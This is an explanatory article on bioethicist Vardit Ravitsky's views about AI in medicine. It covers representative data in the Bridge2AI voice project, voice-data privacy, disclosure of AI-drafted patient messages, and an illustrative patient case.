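# Vardit Ravitsky on governing AI in health care and research

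## Who Vardit Ravitsky is and how she sees AI

Vardit Ravitsky is a bioethicist and the president of The Hastings Center for Bioethics, an independent research institute in the United States. Bioethics is the study of ethical and policy questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences, such as whether parents may edit an embryo's genes or when doctors may stop treating a dying patient. Ravitsky became known for her work on the ethics of reproduction and genetics, and now also works on artificial intelligence in medicine. She wants medicine to adopt AI, as long as the data behind it represent the patients it serves, patients know when clinicians use it, and people supervise it.

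### From philosophy to AI

Ravitsky comes from a family of philosophers. In *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health*, a 2025 podcast episode, she told Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, that at eighteen she thought philosophy was the only profession there was. As a student she liked ethics and the philosophy of science best but did not see how to combine them. In *AI, Trust, and the Future of Bioethics with Vardit Ravitsky, PhD*, a podcast from PRIM&R, an organisation for people who work in research ethics, she says she found the answer by accident. An older friend who was going through IVF asked her to donate an egg. Ravitsky started reading about what genetic parenthood means when several people can have a part in making one baby, and discovered that the books were about bioethics.

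She earned a BA at the Sorbonne, an MA at the University of New Mexico and a PhD at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. According to Harvard Medical School's *Vardit Ravitsky, PhD*, she then held a fellowship in bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, a faculty position in medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, and a full professorship in bioethics at the University of Montreal. She is a past president of the International Association of Bioethics and teaches part-time at Harvard. She also helps lead two federally funded projects that build datasets for medical AI.

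In October 2026 the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US government on health and medicine, elected her a member. The academy commended her work on reproductive health and technologies, gene editing, mitochondrial replacement (swapping the faulty mitochondria in an egg or embryo for a donor's) and the use of AI in health, according to The Hastings Center's *Vardit Ravitsky Elected to the National Academy of Medicine*. AI is a fairly small part of her work. The Hastings Center's *Events* lists talks and panels she took part in that autumn, including one on private IVF, one on what makes a genetic condition "serious" and one on patients' part in medical innovation. AI was one of several topics in a festival conversation she had with the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and Tony Coles.

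Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded The Hastings Center in 1969, and it helped create the field of bioethics. Its scholars do research and write recommendations. It also runs public events and publishes a blog and two journals, the *Hastings Center Report* and *Ethics & Human Research*. Ravitsky told Lee that the work means keeping one eye on the science and the other on the ethics literature. If researchers learn to make an egg or sperm cell from skin, a bioethicist has to understand how they do it, explain it to people outside the laboratory, and work out which existing ethical ideas still apply.

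She treats AI as the next case of the same kind. In the PRIM&R conversation, she presented reproduction, genetics, the end of life and AI as one long inquiry into identity, in which each new technology unsettles people's sense of who they are and how they relate to others. This helps explain why a practical question about software in a clinic often leads to one about what a human being is in her interviews.

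### What she has actually said, and where

Ravitsky seems to have published no op-ed on AI under her own name, so a reader has to piece her views together. Much of the record is talk: podcasts, a radio appearance, question-and-answer pieces on The Hastings Center's website, and the five videos from 2025 in the center's *The Big Question Series*, a collaboration with the Museum of Science in Boston. Spoken answers are good evidence of what she thinks but weaker evidence of exactly how far she would go, since people say things in conversation that they would qualify on paper.

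The PRIM&R transcript needs more care than the other sources because its wording is unreliable, though the gist is usable. PRIM&R rightly labels it approximate and not meant for attribution. One of Ravitsky's answers ends with an offer to smooth the sentences further, apparently left there by a chatbot that someone had used to tidy the text.

She wrote most of her scholarly work on AI with others. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, has five authors, and *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (2025), a journal issue's introduction by Singer, Rakić and colleagues, has four. As a co-author, she is committed to each paper's conclusions, but nobody outside the group can tell which arguments are hers. Institutional documents are even less direct evidence of her views. The Hastings Center's *Ethics of AI in Health and Biomedical Research* lists projects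 she leads alongside essays and articles by many other people.

The sources for 2026 are mainly programmes and announcements. The Hastings Center's *AI versus Human* advertised a talk by her at a New York symposium in May, followed by a debate with the physician Karandeep Singh. She was also scheduled to give opening remarks at a Paris conference in June, according to the programme in The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Existential Threats and Other Disasters* (2026). Neither notice records what she argued. However, a co-authored abstract from the Paris conference discusses what people bring to relationships that a chatbot cannot, and it complicates some of what she had said the year before.

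### The tools and what she expects from them

Clinical AI is AI used in a patient's care, and Ravitsky mostly has four kinds in mind. Diagnostic systems analyse scans, test results or written case histories and suggest what may be wrong with the patient. Ambient scribes record a medical visit and draft the clinician's notes. Triage chatbots ask patients about their first symptoms and suggest what to do next. Drafting tools write replies to patients' messages for a clinician to check and send.

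These products are already in ordinary use. In The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing for general readers, the philosopher Athmeya Jayaram and the medical ethicist Kellie Owens report that health systems are adopting scribes at scale, and that 40% of US physicians use a single tool, Open Evidence, to search the literature and support diagnosis. They also point out that a drafted reply still goes through a clinician who is responsible for it, whereas a patient who consults a chatbot directly may bypass clinicians altogether.

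Ravitsky first came across the subject through diagnostic imaging. People in her field were asking whether software would read mammograms better than radiologists, and whether radiologists would then lose their jobs, their authority with patients or their skill at reading the images. She told Lee that several of those worries carried over to generative AI, the newer kind that produces text and images.

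She is nonetheless enthusiastic about AI. In The Hastings Center's *Inside the Lake Nona Impact Forum*, an interview about a health-technology meeting, she called the opportunities "immense" and started with the AI scribe, which could save doctors hours of paperwork. She argues that it could ease burnout and let doctors pay more attention to their patients, most of whom have sat across from a doctor who looks only at the screen. At a Los Angeles conference in May 2025, she picked out software that uses data from patients' eyes to detect chronic disease early, and described the use of voice recordings in diagnosis, which could help people who have no voice specialist nearby. Both examples appear in the center's account of that conference, also titled *AI in Healthcare*, and both appeal to her because simpler screening might reach rural and underserved communities.

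Scribes address a problem that clinicians have today, and hospitals are buying them for that reason. But the benefit to underserved patients is so far only a possibility. She herself speaks of AI's "potential", and she recognizes that the benefit depends on who gets the tools. In the Lake Nona interview, she named justice as the most challenging part, meaning how to introduce AI so that people who are not well-off benefit too.

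Ravitsky's optimism rests on her view that AI should be compared with the care patients get now, in which human error is common. She suggested to PRIM&R that critics tend to compare it instead with a perfect health system, or with nothing at all. Her rule for judging a new tool is hard to fault, since even a mediocre diagnostic system may do better than a tired doctor.

Applying the rule requires error rates for both clinicians and the tool in question, and Ravitsky gives neither in her interviews. The comparison can also mislead when the two are not doing the same job. Jayaram and Owens cite a point from the physician and writer Dhruv Khullar that language models (the programs behind chatbots) beat doctors at diagnosis when they work from information that doctors have already collected and organised. A model's score on such a test therefore partly reflects human work. These problems don't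 refute Ravitsky, but her baseline has to be measured separately for each tool and task, and across the whole job.

### The line between human and machine

When ChatGPT came out, Ravitsky gave it an ethical dilemma, while her friends were asking it to plan their trips. Within seconds it produced what she described to Lee as a thoughtful and surprisingly nuanced analysis, and it also did well when she asked it to analyze the problem using particular philosophical approaches. She was shocked and "almost sad", because she had hoped all her life that only humans could produce this kind of thinking. Then she began to wonder how it would affect her teaching and writing.

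The story is candid, and awkward for someone who believes in human distinctiveness, because writing fluent moral analysis was one of the more obvious abilities that might have set people apart, and machines can now do it too. Yet when Lee asked whether she saw a hard distinction between humans and machines, she answered with little hesitation, "I think there's a clear line between human and machine." She has read and heard people who think the line is blurred, and she does not believe them.

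She was less clear about what the line consists of. She said that something about humanity is irreplaceable, but not what. She also went from describing the line as it is now to predicting that it will stay clear, then corrected the prediction to a hope. On whether a more general artificial intelligence would amount to consciousness, she said only that it would take a lot of conceptual work to get there, starting with what "consciousness" means. She presents the clear line as a conviction and gives no argument for it in the interview.

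She does give an argument on a related question, whether a machine could deserve moral respect, and there she leans the other way. As an ethicist, she said, she asks not only what makes us human but also what makes us worthy of moral respect and gives us rights. She drew on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. On her reading, Kant held that a moral agent is a being that is rational and can put the categorical imperative into practice (roughly, the demand to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow). She was struck that he applied this to any creature that qualifies, human or otherwise. If respect depends on capacities like these, it isn't limited to one species, and a machine that had them might deserve "a certain type of moral respect". She finds that hard to picture now, but she can see it happening.

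Ravitsky's claim is only about whether a machine could be human, which depends on what kind of creature it is. Whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, and whether it deserves respect, meaning how others ought to treat it, are separate questions. She grants that a machine might one day deserve respect but denies that this would make it human. She leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. On the Kantian view of respect as she describes it, that question need not come up, because the test is rational agency.

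Other philosophers use a different test. Peter Singer, whom she mentioned to Lee as a challenger on the status of animals, ties moral consideration to the capacity to suffer. A machine that reasoned and acted on principle but felt nothing might pass her Kantian test and fail his. A mouse would pass Singer's test because it can suffer, but it would fail hers.

The chatbot that shocked her would probably not pass either. Kant's standard, as she presents it, requires the ability to *implement* the moral law, and writing a good essay about a dilemma falls short of governing one's own conduct by that law.

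Basing respect on capacities has a standard difficulty, which she raised herself by mentioning fetuses and people in a coma. If respect depends on rational agency, they seem to lose their standing while a clever enough machine gains it. She called the landscape fraught and moved on. The difficulty doesn't defeat her point about machines, which requires only that rational agency be *enough* for respect. A person in a coma could deserve respect on some other ground.

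Her statements about how near such machines are do not quite agree. In The Hastings Center's *What Does It Mean to be Human in the Age of AI?*, an episode of the series with the Museum of Science, she speaks of "the emergence of a nonhuman intelligence" as already under way, and asks what happens to being human if we are not the only rational entities. She was asking a general audience this question to start a conversation, so it would be a mistake to take it literally as a claim that machines are close to meeting part of the Kantian condition. The museum also released a clip of less than a minute, *Do You Owe Robots Respect?* (2025), in which she discusses the same subject.

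The Paris abstract is more careful. Ravitsky had left a question open with Lee: if patients feel more heard and better cared for by a machine, are there ethical grounds for resisting that, and what are they? She and her co-authors try to answer it in "What are Humans Good for in the Age of AI?", printed in The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Book of Abstracts* for the June 2026 conference. They start by observing that chatbots can at least mimic, and perhaps fully perform, relationship roles that only people used to fill. Then they look for something morally special about the human contribution that would justify keeping chatbots out of some of those roles on principle.

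They argue that membership of the human species is largely unsatisfactory as a ground. Having a body and being a person are more promising, but a machine could still overcome them. (Ravitsky had already brought up robots that can hug us in the conversation with Lee.) They settle on an activity they call "shared moral governance", which belongs to some relationships and which they want to protect from AI. The abstract does not define the phrase, but it presumably means something like people working out together what they owe each other and holding one another to it.

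This is compatible with the clear line between humans and machines, but it makes that line matter much less. Even if humans and machines are entirely different kinds of thing, that difference doesn't settle who may comfort a patient. On the co-authored view, what matters is what the parties to a relationship do together.

The restriction also seems hard to reconcile with her reading of Kant. A machine that could act on the categorical imperative seems able to take part in shared moral governance, and if it deserved respect as a moral agent, excluding it would require a further reason. Perhaps the authors mean the restriction only for today's chatbots, which are not such agents. Or perhaps they think people should keep this activity for themselves whatever machines become able to do. In that case, Ravitsky would need to explain what matters besides capacities.

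## Whose data medical AI is built on

Ravitsky's conditions for adopting medical AI start with the data. A diagnostic tool learns what disease looks or sounds like from examples, so if the examples leave out some group of people, the tool may fail that group. It is harder to fix this once hospitals are using the tool than to recruit the missing people at the start. She told PRIM&R in 2025 that biased or unrepresentative data would lead to poor results. The projects she works on are based on this idea of starting early. The Responsible AI in Medicine Initiative's *Constructing an Ethics Framework for AI in Biomedical Research* summarises a 2023 seminar in which she described databases that researchers design in advance for trustworthy AI.

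Failures of this kind are easy to miss. If a tool is right 95% of the time for most patients, but only 60% of the time for a group that makes up one patient in twenty, its overall accuracy is still about 93%. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) describes a real case, in software that detects voice disorders. The software scored well overall, but it misclassified healthy speakers over 55 as having a disorder, and speakers aged 14 to 30 who did have one as healthy.

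The study supports her worry but complicates her remedy. The researchers suspected that part of the trouble came from a ready-made speech model inside the software, which better recruitment for a new dataset would not fix. They also tried recalibrating the software for each group, adjusting its scores to match the actual likelihood of disease in that group. This can be done after the software is built, possibly at low cost, but it works only if somebody wrote down the speakers' ages, and it can't make up for people whom nobody recorded.

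### What "inclusive" can mean

"Inclusive" AI can mean at least three things, and Ravitsky calls for all of them. The data should be representative, with enough people from the groups on whom a tool will be used for it to work for them. Those affected should help decide what researchers collect and why. They should also have fair access to the finished tool.

A project can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. A company could buy recordings from every region of a country without asking anyone there what they would accept. A patient panel could approve a study that recruits in only one city. A tool that works equally well for everyone may still cost more than a rural clinic can afford.

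The demands can also conflict. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026), which Ravitsky co-authored, reviews 65 articles on the ethics, law and social effects of such data. It notes that recordings from Indigenous communities with oral traditions can involve rights over cultural heritage. More recordings from such a community would make a dataset more representative, but the community might reasonably feel worse off if it had no control over them.

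### Bridge2AI and its voice project

Bridge2AI (Bridge to Artificial Intelligence) is a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that builds datasets for AI research. According to the NIH's Common Fund Data Ecosystem, the agency created the programme because most existing biomedical data are too incomplete for machine learning. Four projects each collect a different type of data, and Ravitsky is a principal investigator for the ethics work in two of them.

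One of Ravitsky's projects maps the structure of human cells. AI models can often predict a person's traits from their genes without showing how the genes produce those traits, and The Hastings Center describes the maps as a way to fill in the missing mechanism. The ethics team works out guidance on how researchers should develop, share and use the resulting data and AI. Laboratories commonly grow such cells from a single donor's sample, so representation depends on which few donors researchers choose.

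The voice project raises the question more directly. A voice biomarker is a measurable feature of the voice that may indicate disease, such as a tremor or an unusually flat pitch. Volunteers sit with a tablet and, when possible, a headset. They hold a vowel, slide from a high note to a low one, read set passages and talk freely. They also answer questions about their health and things that affect the voice, such as smoking. According to the protocols in *bridge2ai-redcap* (Bensoussan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an adult session takes roughly 39 to 46 minutes and produces 41 to 47 recordings.

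The project covers five categories of disease. The examples below come from The Hastings Center's *Bridge2AI*, and the vocal signs come from *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026), the current release of the adult data.

| Category | Examples | What researchers listen for |
|---|---|---|
| Voice disorders | Cancer of the larynx, vocal fold paralysis | Changes in how the vocal folds vibrate |
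| Neurological disorders | Parkinson's, Alzheimer's, stroke, ALS | Slurred, slow or monotonous speech; tremor |
| Mood and psychiatric disorders | Depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia | Lower, flatter pitch in depression; higher pitch in anxiety |
| Respiratory disorders | Pneumonia, chronic lung disease, heart failure | Changes in breath, cough and voice |
| Childhood conditions | Autism, speech delay | Differences in developing speech |

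Disorders of the larynx are the best studied of these categories. Bensoussan and her co-authors criticize much of the psychiatric research for using small samples and giving little information about the participants, which is one reason to build a larger dataset.

### Why a voice is hard to anonymise

Deleting a patient's name from a blood result removes most of what would identify them to a stranger, but deleting it from a recording leaves their voice, which can still identify them. Malo and colleagues report that the usual safeguards, such as encryption and de-identification, are harder to apply to speech than to a face or an iris, partly because people never say the same thing in quite the same way, so their speech has no fixed pattern. A recording may also reveal the speaker's age, native language, social class or level of intoxication, though a recording of breathing reveals less than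 one of conversation.

The voice project handles this by releasing measurements instead of audio. Researchers who register and sign an agreement get spectrograms (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time), with every second time slice removed to make speakers harder to recognise. They don't get transcripts of free speech or the numerical profiles that software uses to tell speakers apart. Anyone who wants the original audio must apply to a committee and get their institution's approval. The children's recordings have similar protection, and PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) limits the published children's data to non-commercial research.

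Bridge2AI Voice's agreement for an early release allows commercial research on the adult data. Users may not try to identify participants or share the data with outsiders without authorisation, and they must report breaches and destroy their copies on request. Because these terms depend on users keeping their promises, they deter careless or honest users better than determined ones.

Consent is harder still. Staff ask eligible patients to agree both to the recording and to the sharing of their data. But early in the project, in an interview for Bandura and Fox-Smith's *Building a Bridge2AI* in *The Harvard Crimson*, Ravitsky said that the research itself might "discover new ways of identifying people". A promise of confidentiality made honestly could therefore turn out to be false. She saw the problem as how to tell volunteers about a risk that will change after they sign.

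In the same interview she said that privacy is now "either completely gone or has no meaning", and that the choice is between defending old models of it and developing better ones. The first claim is an overstatement, since the project deletes half the slices of its spectrograms to protect privacy, which would be pointless if privacy had no meaning. Her second point still holds, because a signature at the start of a study is weak protection by itself. The controls therefore have to continue for as long as anyone holds the data.

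### Who is in the dataset

The first release, announced in PhysioNet's *New Dataset* (2025), had 306 participants. The current one, version 4.0.0, has 48,226 recordings (about 190 hours) from 1,370 adults at five sites in the United States and Canada. It includes 263 controls. Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues released a second version of the children's data, which are separate, in October (*Bridge2AI-Voice Pediatric Dataset*, 2026).

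Bandura and Fox-Smith report that Yael Bensoussan's team set quotas for race, ethnicity and accent at the outset, and worked with clinics in poorer areas to meet them. The public description of version 4.0.0 of the dataset gives no breakdown by race or sex, though registered users can check participants' demographic answers in the files. It does list language, and 23 participants, under 2%, completed the session in Spanish. They are spread over several diseases and a control group, which leaves only a handful of people in each, far too few to show whether a tool works for Spanish speakers.

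The team enrols patients who come to specialty clinics and similar institutions, so its data probably include few of the people Ravitsky most hopes to help, those who never reach a specialist. Long sessions are another barrier to taking part. Malo and colleagues cite research in which people with Alzheimer's found speech tasks humiliating. They also note that studies often exclude people with aphasia, who have lost some of their ability to use language and might benefit greatly from the technology.

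For version 4.0.0, an automated pipeline checked the quality of every recording, partly by running two speech recognisers on it, and the team left out the ones it flagged. This removed 5,752 recordings that were in the previous release. Many presumably contained noise or botched tasks. But if the recognisers perform poorly on strong accents or impaired speech, the check could exclude the speakers whom the quotas brought in. The team could test this by comparing the people it dropped with the people it kept.

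Privacy similarly conflicts with representation. To find out whether a tool fails a group, researchers need to know who belongs to it, but each extra fact about a participant makes that person easier to identify. The project merges some questionnaire answers that very few people chose into broader categories. This protects those individuals, but it can also hide the smallest groups from anyone checking whether a tool works for them. The best compromise seems to be to give approved researchers the finer detail under tighter controls, as the project already does with raw audio and some medical details, although this means fewer outsiders can check.

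### Asking people what they want

Ravitsky also co-authored a study in the journal *Digital Health* on what voice-AI experts, clinicians, patients and others think would make the technology ethical and trustworthy. The Hastings Center's announcement, *What Would Make Voice AI in Health Care Ethical and Trustworthy?*, lists the themes as transparency, informed consent, privacy, fairness, inclusivity and user trust. It doesn't give the number of participants or describe where the groups disagreed. The disagreements would be the most useful thing to know, because almost everyone favours both privacy and fairness until getting more of one means giving up some of the other.

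She has a practical reason for asking. She told Bandura and Fox-Smith that if researchers can't explain to the public why medical AI is reliable, people will resist it and lose the benefits, and she compared this with vaccine hesitancy during the pandemic. That is sensible, but trust is different from fairness, since patients can trust a tool that misses their disease or distrust one that works. A study of opinions can show what people fear and which terms they would accept, but finding out whether a tool treats people fairly requires error rates for each group, measured where clinicians use it. Answering a researcher's questions also doesn't give participants power over the project. For that, they would need something like seats on the committee that decides who gets the recordings.

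### Can voice AI narrow health gaps?

Ravitsky wants these technologies to close "the health gap between the Global South and the Global North" and the gaps within countries. She reasons that a standard, cheap test makes expert judgment available where there are no experts. The remote voice diagnosis she described in Los Angeles fits this reasoning. But The Hastings Center reports that she also discussed a new danger there, that criminals could use recordings to make deepfakes and steal people's identities.

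Voice is a good candidate for this because recording it costs little, requires no needle and can be done remotely. A held vowel or a cough may also work better across languages than conversation does.

Still, for the recordings to improve health, the test has to work on people unlike those in the dataset, which comes entirely from two rich countries. The wider scholarship also comes mostly from richer countries. Of the articles that Malo and colleagues map by country, two came from India, one from Colombia and the rest from richer places. Somebody also has to treat the diseases that the test finds. Where the nearest specialist is a day's travel away, false alarms like those in *Beyond Global Metrics* would send healthy older people on expensive journeys. Ravitsky's usual comparison with the care people have now supports her case here, since many of them have none. But if no treatment follows,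 a test may not be better than no care.

So far the market is moving toward patients who already have doctors. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, from September 2026, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved these tools and that few clinics use them. One of the first to enter clinical work, made by Canary Speech, is built into Microsoft's ambient scribe, so it will reach the clinics that can buy a scribe. Bridge2AI's terms don't do much about this. The early agreement stops users from claiming rights that would block access to the data or to conclusions drawn from them, but it lets users own later discoveries. None of its terms requires a company to sell a finished tool at a price a poor clinic could afford. Her hope is plausible for voice in particular, but it depends on money and policy that a dataset can't supply.

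### Equity under political pressure

In 2025 the word "diversity" had become a liability for American research institutions, and some feared for their funding. Ravitsky told PRIM&R that The Hastings Center would nonetheless put more weight on justice and equity in its new five-year plan. Her main reason was that health disparities in the United States remain terrible, whatever the political climate. She also thought an institution shouldn't rewrite its mission each time the news changes, and she and other leaders in the field had agreed to avoid hasty reactions. To her, holding firm included listening to people outside her circle and asking what they mean by contested words such as "diversity".

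The need for better care is a stronger reason than loyalty to an institution's mission, since even an institution with a bad mission could appeal to loyalty. Ravitsky has an even better argument for representative data: a diagnostic tool that fails older patients or Spanish speakers is faulty, whatever one's politics. That argument doesn't extend to fair access, because a scanner that only rich hospitals can afford may work perfectly. To object to it, she has to argue from justice.

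Bridge2AI's future is uncertain. Its budget fell from $55.0 million in the 2025 fiscal year to $1.3 million in 2026, according to the NIH Common Fund's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026), which requests $13.8 million for 2027 to launch a second stage. The fund supports programmes for limited periods and 2026 fell between two stages, so the drop isn't proof of a political cut. NIH plans to support three to five research centres from August 2027, according to its July forecast, *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (2026). The centres would develop ways to make AI research "trustworthy, reproducible and explainable". The forecast doesn't mention equity or representative data, although the centres could address both when they evaluate AI models.

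## What patients should be told and who should supervise the AI

Ravitsky thinks that, for now, doctors should tell patients when they use an AI tool, even one that works well for everyone. She helped run an experiment on this kind of disclosure, and at first sight its results give hospitals a reason not to tell patients.

### The patient-message study

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked people to judge replies to three invented patients. One wanted a prescription refill, one asked about a side effect, and one had a scan that showed a possible cancer. Doctors wrote one reply to each patient, and GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, wrote another, which doctors checked and barely changed. Some replies were labeled as written by a doctor, some were labeled as written by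 AI, and some had no label. Many of the labels were false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

They sent the surveys to 2,511 volunteers on a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. Respondents rated the AI's replies higher than the doctors', by 0.30 points on a five-point scale for satisfaction and by 0.43 for how cared for they felt. But respondents were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI than when it named a doctor, and 0.09 points less than when there was no label, regardless of who had written the reply. The researchers found no sign that the label mattered more for serious topics.

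These effects are small, and 78% of responses to replies with an AI label still expressed satisfaction. The effects of text and label also seem to be additive, since the researchers found no interaction between them, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. If so, an honestly labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled doctor's reply. A hospital could then disclose its use of AI and still keep over half of the satisfaction it gained by using it.

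Ravitsky told Lee that a hospital that cared only about patient satisfaction would send the AI's text without disclosing that AI wrote it. She rejects this because patients have a right to know what is happening in their care and because concealment puts long-term trust at risk. Cavalier and colleagues add that hiding the use of AI would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians.

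The argument from trust, unlike the right to know, depends on survey evidence, and the study didn't follow trust over time. Bottrell (2026), in *The Use of AI in Clinical Contexts Could Harm Trust*, cites a survey of 17 countries in which 61% of people were ambivalent about trusting AI or unwilling to trust it, and warns that their distrust could spread to clinicians who use it. Telling patients about the AI might therefore reduce trust now, but hiding it might reduce trust more if they find out. Ravitsky assumes that the loss from being found out is larger, which seems likely for a secret recording but less likely for a reply about a prescription refill.

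She also told Lee that people who saw no label "probably assumed" a clinician had written the reply. The researchers didn't ask them. They inferred it because satisfaction was about the same whether the reply had no label or was labelled as a doctor's, and they say the inference still needs testing. Their respondents were also older and better educated than the people who didn't respond, and they were judging imaginary messages. The preference for AI's writing does recur elsewhere. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found mixed results that often favoured AI.

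In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked which of five disclosures people liked best. The favourite, with a third of first choices, was the shortest, which Duke planned to use: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The sentence is reassuring, but it is misleading if software wrote the message and Dr. T. approved it almost unchanged, as the doctors in the study did. "Drafted by software and checked by Dr. T." would be shorter and more honest.

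### Does expecting AI count as being informed?

Ravitsky told Lee that her disclosure rule might become unnecessary in two years or less. By then, most messages might come from AI, and surveys might show that patients assume so, in which case they would already be informed.

This reasoning is too quick, because a patient may assume that software drafts refill replies without knowing that it also helped choose her treatment. Surveys only show what most people assume, and Ravitsky herself said that "maybe not your grandmother" would know about AI in messages. Older patients, who tend to need the most care, could be the ones left uninformed. Patients who once knew about the AI could also forget it is there, and they would hardly be informed either. In The Hastings Center's Lake Nona interview, Ravitsky wondered whether AI might become common enough for this to happen, as it has with phones.

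Expecting something is also different from agreeing to it. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* compares the argument that AI is here to stay with an intruder telling a householder to get used to him. This is a fair warning against treating familiarity as consent, but the comparison would be unfair to Ravitsky, who says only that AI's spread may change what doctors need to tell patients.

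Ravitsky's time limit on disclosure makes more sense if the point is to avoid misleading people. When Lee asked her about a video call with a perfect replica of the patient's doctor, she thought it was different from a text message because the patient would have good reason to believe the doctor was there. On this view, disclosure is required for as long as patients would be misled without it, so the duty could lapse for routine messages but remain for replicas. But Ravitsky also defends disclosure as a way to let patients decide how they communicate. That reason has no time limit, because a patient who assumes that AI writes all her messages may still want a doctor to write the next one.

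### Is it unfair to single out AI?

Ravitsky has another doubt about her rule. She asked Lee whether demands for consent and disclosure reflect AI exceptionalism, which means holding AI to stricter standards than comparable human practice only because it is AI. Patients can't see inside a doctor's brain either, and they don't know how the doctor performed on a procedure last year or whether the doctor is tired or behind on the literature. Ravitsky left the question open, but she doesn't want standards so high that patients lose the benefits of AI.

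Treating doctors and AI equally could also mean telling patients more about doctors. Ravitsky doesn't mention that everyone knows doctors get tired and make mistakes, whereas a patient may not know that any software is involved. Patients can also ask a doctor for reasons, although the answer may make the doctor's thinking seem more orderly than it was.

Mello, Char and Xu (2025) give her doubt some support in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*. They point out that doctors don't usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers with patients, even though these affect treatment. But US law requires doctors to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept care. In surveys they cite, 60% of adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be told. The law might therefore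 require doctors to mention AI because patients are wary of it, whether or not the wariness is fair.

Ravitsky's two positions are consistent if she wants patients to be told about AI but not to have a right to refuse every tool. Notice is easy to give and doesn't require AI to be more accurate than doctors. She seems to lean this way, since she questioned her own suggestion that patients should be able to say no, asking, "Really? Is that the world we live in now?" She does invoke informed consent for scribes, but that has little to do with AI, since a doctor who recorded the appointment on tape should also ask.

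In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that consent suits tools patients can freely choose, such as a chatbot that screens them for depression before therapy. It doesn't suit an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that a hospital builds into its records system, since patients typically can't opt out. Hospitals need good evidence for both kinds of tool, and telling patients about a faulty tool doesn't make it acceptable to use.

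### The case of Mrs. Jones

The Hastings Center's *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI* follows an imaginary patient through five encounters with AI. It comes from Hastings on the Hill, a project for policymakers that Ravitsky directs. She also co-wrote the paper that proposed such a tool, according to the center's *Understanding a Patient's AI Medical Journey*. The wording of the case may not be hers, though.

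Mrs. Jones finds a dark spot on her neck and texts a photo to her health provider's digital service. Within seconds a chatbot replies with questions, some sympathy and a link for booking an appointment. She thinks she is dealing with a clinician, a mistake that a clear notice in the chat would correct. Ravitsky also suggests letting patients opt out, but acknowledges that this may cost more and may become impossible as AI spreads.

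Liability is harder to determine. If the chatbot had wrongly reassured her, she might be able to sue the clinician for malpractice, the developer for a defective product, or either of them for negligence, depending on the state. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably treat a chatbot that triages patients by itself as a medical device and require evidence that it is safe and effective.

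At Mrs. Jones's appointment, the doctor looks at her and asks careful questions while an ambient scribe records the visit without her knowledge. The document's summary wrongly describes the doctor as candid about the scribe. The scribe also suggests a diagnosis and a follow-up, which the doctor approves after small edits. The scribe's vendor may reuse the data. The document acknowledges that asking for consent and checking the notes both take time.

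One case shows why hospitals need both. *The Doctor Let AI Summarise the Visit*, a Hebrew report by Eitan Gefen (2026) for the news site ynet, describes a woman who agreed to let AI record her visit to a urologist. She later found that her medical letter falsely listed her as taking psychedelic mushrooms. Her consent didn't prevent the mistake, and the doctor's review evidently failed to catch it. Still, a patient who knows that software drafted her notes has a reason to read them. In The Hastings Center's briefing on AI in health care, Jayaram and Owens say it is unclear whether the clinician, the health system or the vendor is responsible for such errors.

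Next, the doctor examines the spot with a handheld device. Mrs. Jones asks what it does. The doctor says it analyses pictures of skin and is FDA-approved, so she shouldn't worry. This description of the device is true, but it leaves out that the device uses AI, is new, may have been trained on too few people with her skin type, and heavily influenced the decision to send her for a biopsy. Her direct question is a strong reason to give her a full answer.

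But a full answer wouldn't make the device accurate. The document recommends testing such devices on the kinds of people who will use them, though it notes that delay could harm patients who need them sooner. Mrs. Jones's biopsy will show whether the device was right. The people it wrongly clears are most at risk, because they may never get one.

The AI then estimates a moderate risk of melanoma and offers a choice between watchful waiting and immediate surgery. The doctor leans toward waiting and doesn't tell Mrs. Jones that AI shaped this advice or that surgery was an option. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a man has given informed consent to prostate surgery if his doctor never mentions that AI recommended it. For Mrs. Jones, the doctor's failure to mention surgery is the more serious problem, and it would be just as serious if AI had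 not been involved.

A patient might prefer surgery because waiting would frighten her, or prefer to wait because she dreads the operation. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that a predicted outcome doesn't settle what a particular patient should do. It acknowledges that explaining AI's role takes clinicians' time. It also suggests that the FDA could require labels telling doctors how to verify a result, for example by checking parts of a biopsy slide themselves.

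Finally, her insurer's algorithm rates the follow-up imaging "low priority" and denies it automatically. The agent she eventually reaches can't explain why. Mrs. Jones needs a reason she can dispute and a person with the power to reverse the decision, which would help her more than knowing that AI made it. The document recommends both, though it notes that making decisions explainable may add to costs.

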